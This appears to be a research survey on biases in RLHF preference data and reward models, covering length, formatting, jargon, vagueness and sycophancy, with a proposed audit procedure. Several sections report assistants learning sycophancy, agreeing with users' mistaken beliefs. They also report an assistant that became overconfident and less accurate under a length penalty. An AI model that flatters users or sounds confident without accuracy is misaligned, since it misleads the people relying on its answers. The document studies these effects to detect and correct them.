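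Developers limit how far training changes an assistant by penalising it for moving away from the model they started with. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which a bonus for one answer multiplies its odds over another by e^(bonus/penalty strength). Suppose raters chose the long answer over the short one 60% of the time, and the assistant starts out giving each equally often. With a penalty strength of 1, it learns to give the long answer 60% of the time, as the raters did. With a strength of 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and it gives the long answer 98% of the time.

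### What goes with a higher rating

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings of AI answers, although the survey of their priorities had not asked about it. After controlling for the prompt, the answering model and the answer's position, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusals or disclaimers took away 2.14.

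Length is not the strongest predictor of preference in every dataset. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses a French website where users vote between two anonymous answers. When formatting, length and language were modelled together, many of their associations with votes overlapped, and the most stable associations were with bold text and varied vocabulary. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), length helped only modestly to predict which answer people preferred, while toxicity and the similarity between prompt and answer helped more.

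These are all correlations. Annotators may prefer a longer answer because it covers more of the question, and an auditor has to distinguish this from a preference for length itself.

### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of a less visible feature, sycophancy, which means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief. The study used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features.

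The regression predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (72%). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, which corresponds to a regression coefficient of about 0.24.

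For a harder test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with answers that agreed convincingly. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an assistant released in 2023, scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the preference for agreement because the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The crowdworkers had no internet access, and the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary flattery would probably succeed less often.

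Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the assistant gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated their mistakes more often. But when the researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection), it repeated users' mistakes less often. The assistant was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so raters' choices can explain only part of the behaviour.

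### Isolating five features with edited pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. For each prompt, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites instead of using the original, so that both versions would have any side effects of rewriting.

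The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features and had three people judge every pair. Paid participants judged four of the sets. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness set because it required expert knowledge. The table shows how often four reward models and the human majority chose the version with more of the feature.

| Feature | What the edit adds | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
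| Length | More words | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | Lists | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | Technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims with little detail | About 61% | Much lower |
| Sycophancy | Agreement and validation | Slightly lower than people | About 50% |

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed most on jargon and vagueness (over 50%) and least on structure. Three general-purpose language models, also tested as judges, chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, so a developer who replaces human raters with such a judge may get more flattery.

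The edits sometimes changed more than the feature being tested. In the researchers' example for length, a one-line answer about exercise grew to mention jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so it gained facts and jargon as well as words. For structure, the prompt printed for the second rewrite is an instruction to remove agreeable language and does not mention lists. That may be a misprint, but it makes the structure pairs hard to check.

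The human annotators also disagreed with each other more than a majority vote suggests. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous verdict and 2/3 for a two-to-one verdict, so the minimum is 67%. The 71.9% agreement for length therefore means that the three annotators were unanimous on only about 16% of pairs, compared with 22% for sycophancy and 57% for vagueness. Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, or less if some of them could answer "tie". Part of the disagreement between models and people on length and sycophancy is therefore probably noise in the human labels.

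### From the training data to the reward model

All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that collection, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. They chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon.

The jargon figure shows why an auditor needs edited pairs. People chose the answer with jargon slightly more than half the time in the training data, but only 20.9% of the time in the edited pairs. Technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise, and raters may have been rewarding that expertise. The reward models seem to have learned to reward the terms themselves. On the edited pairs, the five features correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

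To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
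|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But only the improvements on jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance. Disagreement on structure and sycophancy rose slightly because the models had not favoured these features more than people did. In every added pair, the response with the feature is the rejected one, so the method pushes a model away from the feature whether or not the model overvalued it.

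### Correcting one feature can strengthen another

The repaired models did well on fixed pairs, but developers use a reward model to train an assistant, which then produces answers unlike those in the test. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* how a correction can go wrong during this training. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for every token in the answer. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

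| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in word pieces | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the assistant also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, and its sycophancy did not change reliably. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes.

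A likely reason is that dropping phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" shortens an answer and makes it sound more confident, and reward models tend to score a confident tone higher. This explains the confidence better than it explains the loss of accuracy, which could also come from having less room to work out an answer.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of pairs can show whether a correction succeeded, moved the problem to another feature or went too far. They construct cases in which every such score is identical, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. The cases differ only in the model that developers start from, which determines which answers training leads to.

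They also re-examined a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Over a whole test set, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the adjustment, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before.

A survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases found that none reported enough to show that a correction had worked. Five showed real quality falling in at least one setting, including two in the surveyors' own re-evaluation. Another 12 reported better results after optimisation but did not measure enough of the other features that might have changed. The remaining 13 did not measure real quality after optimisation.

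*RRM* (2024) reports results for assistants trained with a repaired reward model. The repair adds data meant to remove preferences that hold regardless of the prompt, such as those for length or format. An assistant trained with the repaired model won 52.49% of comparisons on a benchmark that adjusts for length, compared with 33.46% for one trained with the ordinary model. Such a win rate is better evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs, but it does not measure whether the assistant also became more confident or more agreeable.

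### How much preferred answers flatter

Agreeing with the user is a fault only if the user is wrong or the answer should add a qualification. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. In a check on 299 examples, this grader matched the human majority 92% of the time.

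They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries, collected to study differences in values. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns with the Bradley–Terry formula, using only pairs in which one answer was more validating.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Preferred answer less validating | Implied bonus |
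|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference as weak, since ties were the most common result and the gaps between the second and fourth columns were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. The implied bonus is more concerning, because in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena it is close to the 0.41 in the length example, and ties do not reduce it. The bonus is only a rough figure, because the more validating answer may also have been better in other ways.

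People often preferred the more validating answer where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, they favoured it by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less validating answer (−2.3). Chatbot Arena was the exception, with a gap of 23.4 points in favour of validating these invalid claims.

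These results are consistent with those of Sharma, who also found agreement to be one influence among several. But they weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery from raters who like it. A reward model might still learn to reward all agreement if most of the agreement in its training data was deserved. The researchers examined the labels but did not train a model on them, so they could not tell whether this happens.

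The three datasets also had different judges and instructions, which may explain some of the variation. Instructions also matter when a language model does the judging. The researchers had a model write a scoring guide for "supportiveness", and the guide penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". They trained a small model with guides for 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and again with guides for the opposite of each value. The first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%.

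### Whether strain changes what raters choose

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fifth of judgements come from such raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose these answers, the overall share rises from 50% to 53%, a bonus of about 0.12 in log-odds. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this bias, and agreement checks could miss it because stressed raters may agree with each other.

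The researchers have not tested this on real raters, and their figures are only illustrative. They plan a pilot on three versions of one publicly available model to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. Even a positive result would not show that strain changed raters' choices. Showing that would require either a controlled experiment or records of what raters had seen and how they judged over time, which companies rarely publish.

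### When a preference for length or lists is real

As in the written datasets, the judgements may be skewed as a whole even if each one is easy to defend. Asking more people to judge in the same hurry would not correct the skew.

An NLI dataset is faulty if the hypothesis alone reveals the label, but preference ratings can reasonably depend on an answer's form, because form is part of what people are judging. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a complicated question may need a long reply. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the association between length and rating was stronger for longer prompts, as one would expect if raters partly wanted fuller answers to fuller questions.

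People in Bharadwaj's study chose the version with a list about as often as the reward models did, and training against lists moved the models away from people's judgement. Balancing preference data until lists no longer predict the choice would remove something users want, although the same approach is reasonable for the word "not" in SNLI.

Preferences that reflect real merits in an answer can still be a poor guide to what matters. Across the 5,168 comparisons of clinical answers in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the choices than differences in safety did. Clarity and completeness are merits rather than artefacts, but a developer who needs safe medical answers should measure safety separately.

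For ambiguous features such as length, it helps to ask whether the same people would still prefer the longer answer if they had time to read both and check the facts.

### An audit procedure

The steps below combine methods from these studies. Nobody has tested them together.

1. Predict the choice from surface features alone. This corresponds to the partial-input probes for written datasets. For each pair, subtract one answer's features from the other's and fit a logistic regression to the choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) uses 13 features that software can count, including words, sentences, list items, code blocks and exclamation marks. Add the answer's position on the screen, and phrases that express confidence or agreement. The regression is itself a Bradley–Terry model, so each weight is a bonus on the same scale as the 0.41 above. Estimate the features together, since they overlap,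 and split the data by prompt and, in a second run, by rater.

2. Look for features that nobody thought to list. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that turns existing preference data into short written principles and has a language model test how well they explain the choices. An auditor can read the principles and add any suspicious ones to the regression.

3. Have people judge a random sample again, carefully. Give them enough time and access to sources, pay them by the hour, and ask for reasons. Suppose the longer answer won 60% of the original judgements and wins 54% of the careful ones. The bonus falls from 0.41 to 0.16, and the difference is the part most likely to come from haste. With 400 pairs, each share is uncertain by about five points either way, so confirming a gap of this size would take a larger sample. Careful raters can have biases as well, and factual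 questions need an independent check.

4. Test the reward model with edited pairs. Add one feature, rewrite the answer again to remove it, and have people confirm that the facts are the same in both versions. Then compare how often the reward model and the careful raters choose the version with the feature. The target is the raters' rate, which may be well above or below 50%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) adds a useful check by paraphrasing every answer and testing whether reward models keep their preferences. Paraphrases can leave length and layout much the same, so they do not replace the edits.

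5. After any correction, examine the answers it leads to. Train an assistant briefly with the corrected reward model, or use best-of-N selection, and compare the results with those from the uncorrected one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and repeating the test with a second starting model from a different family. If the answers are shorter but more of them are wrong, the correction has failed, whatever the reward model scores on fixed pairs.
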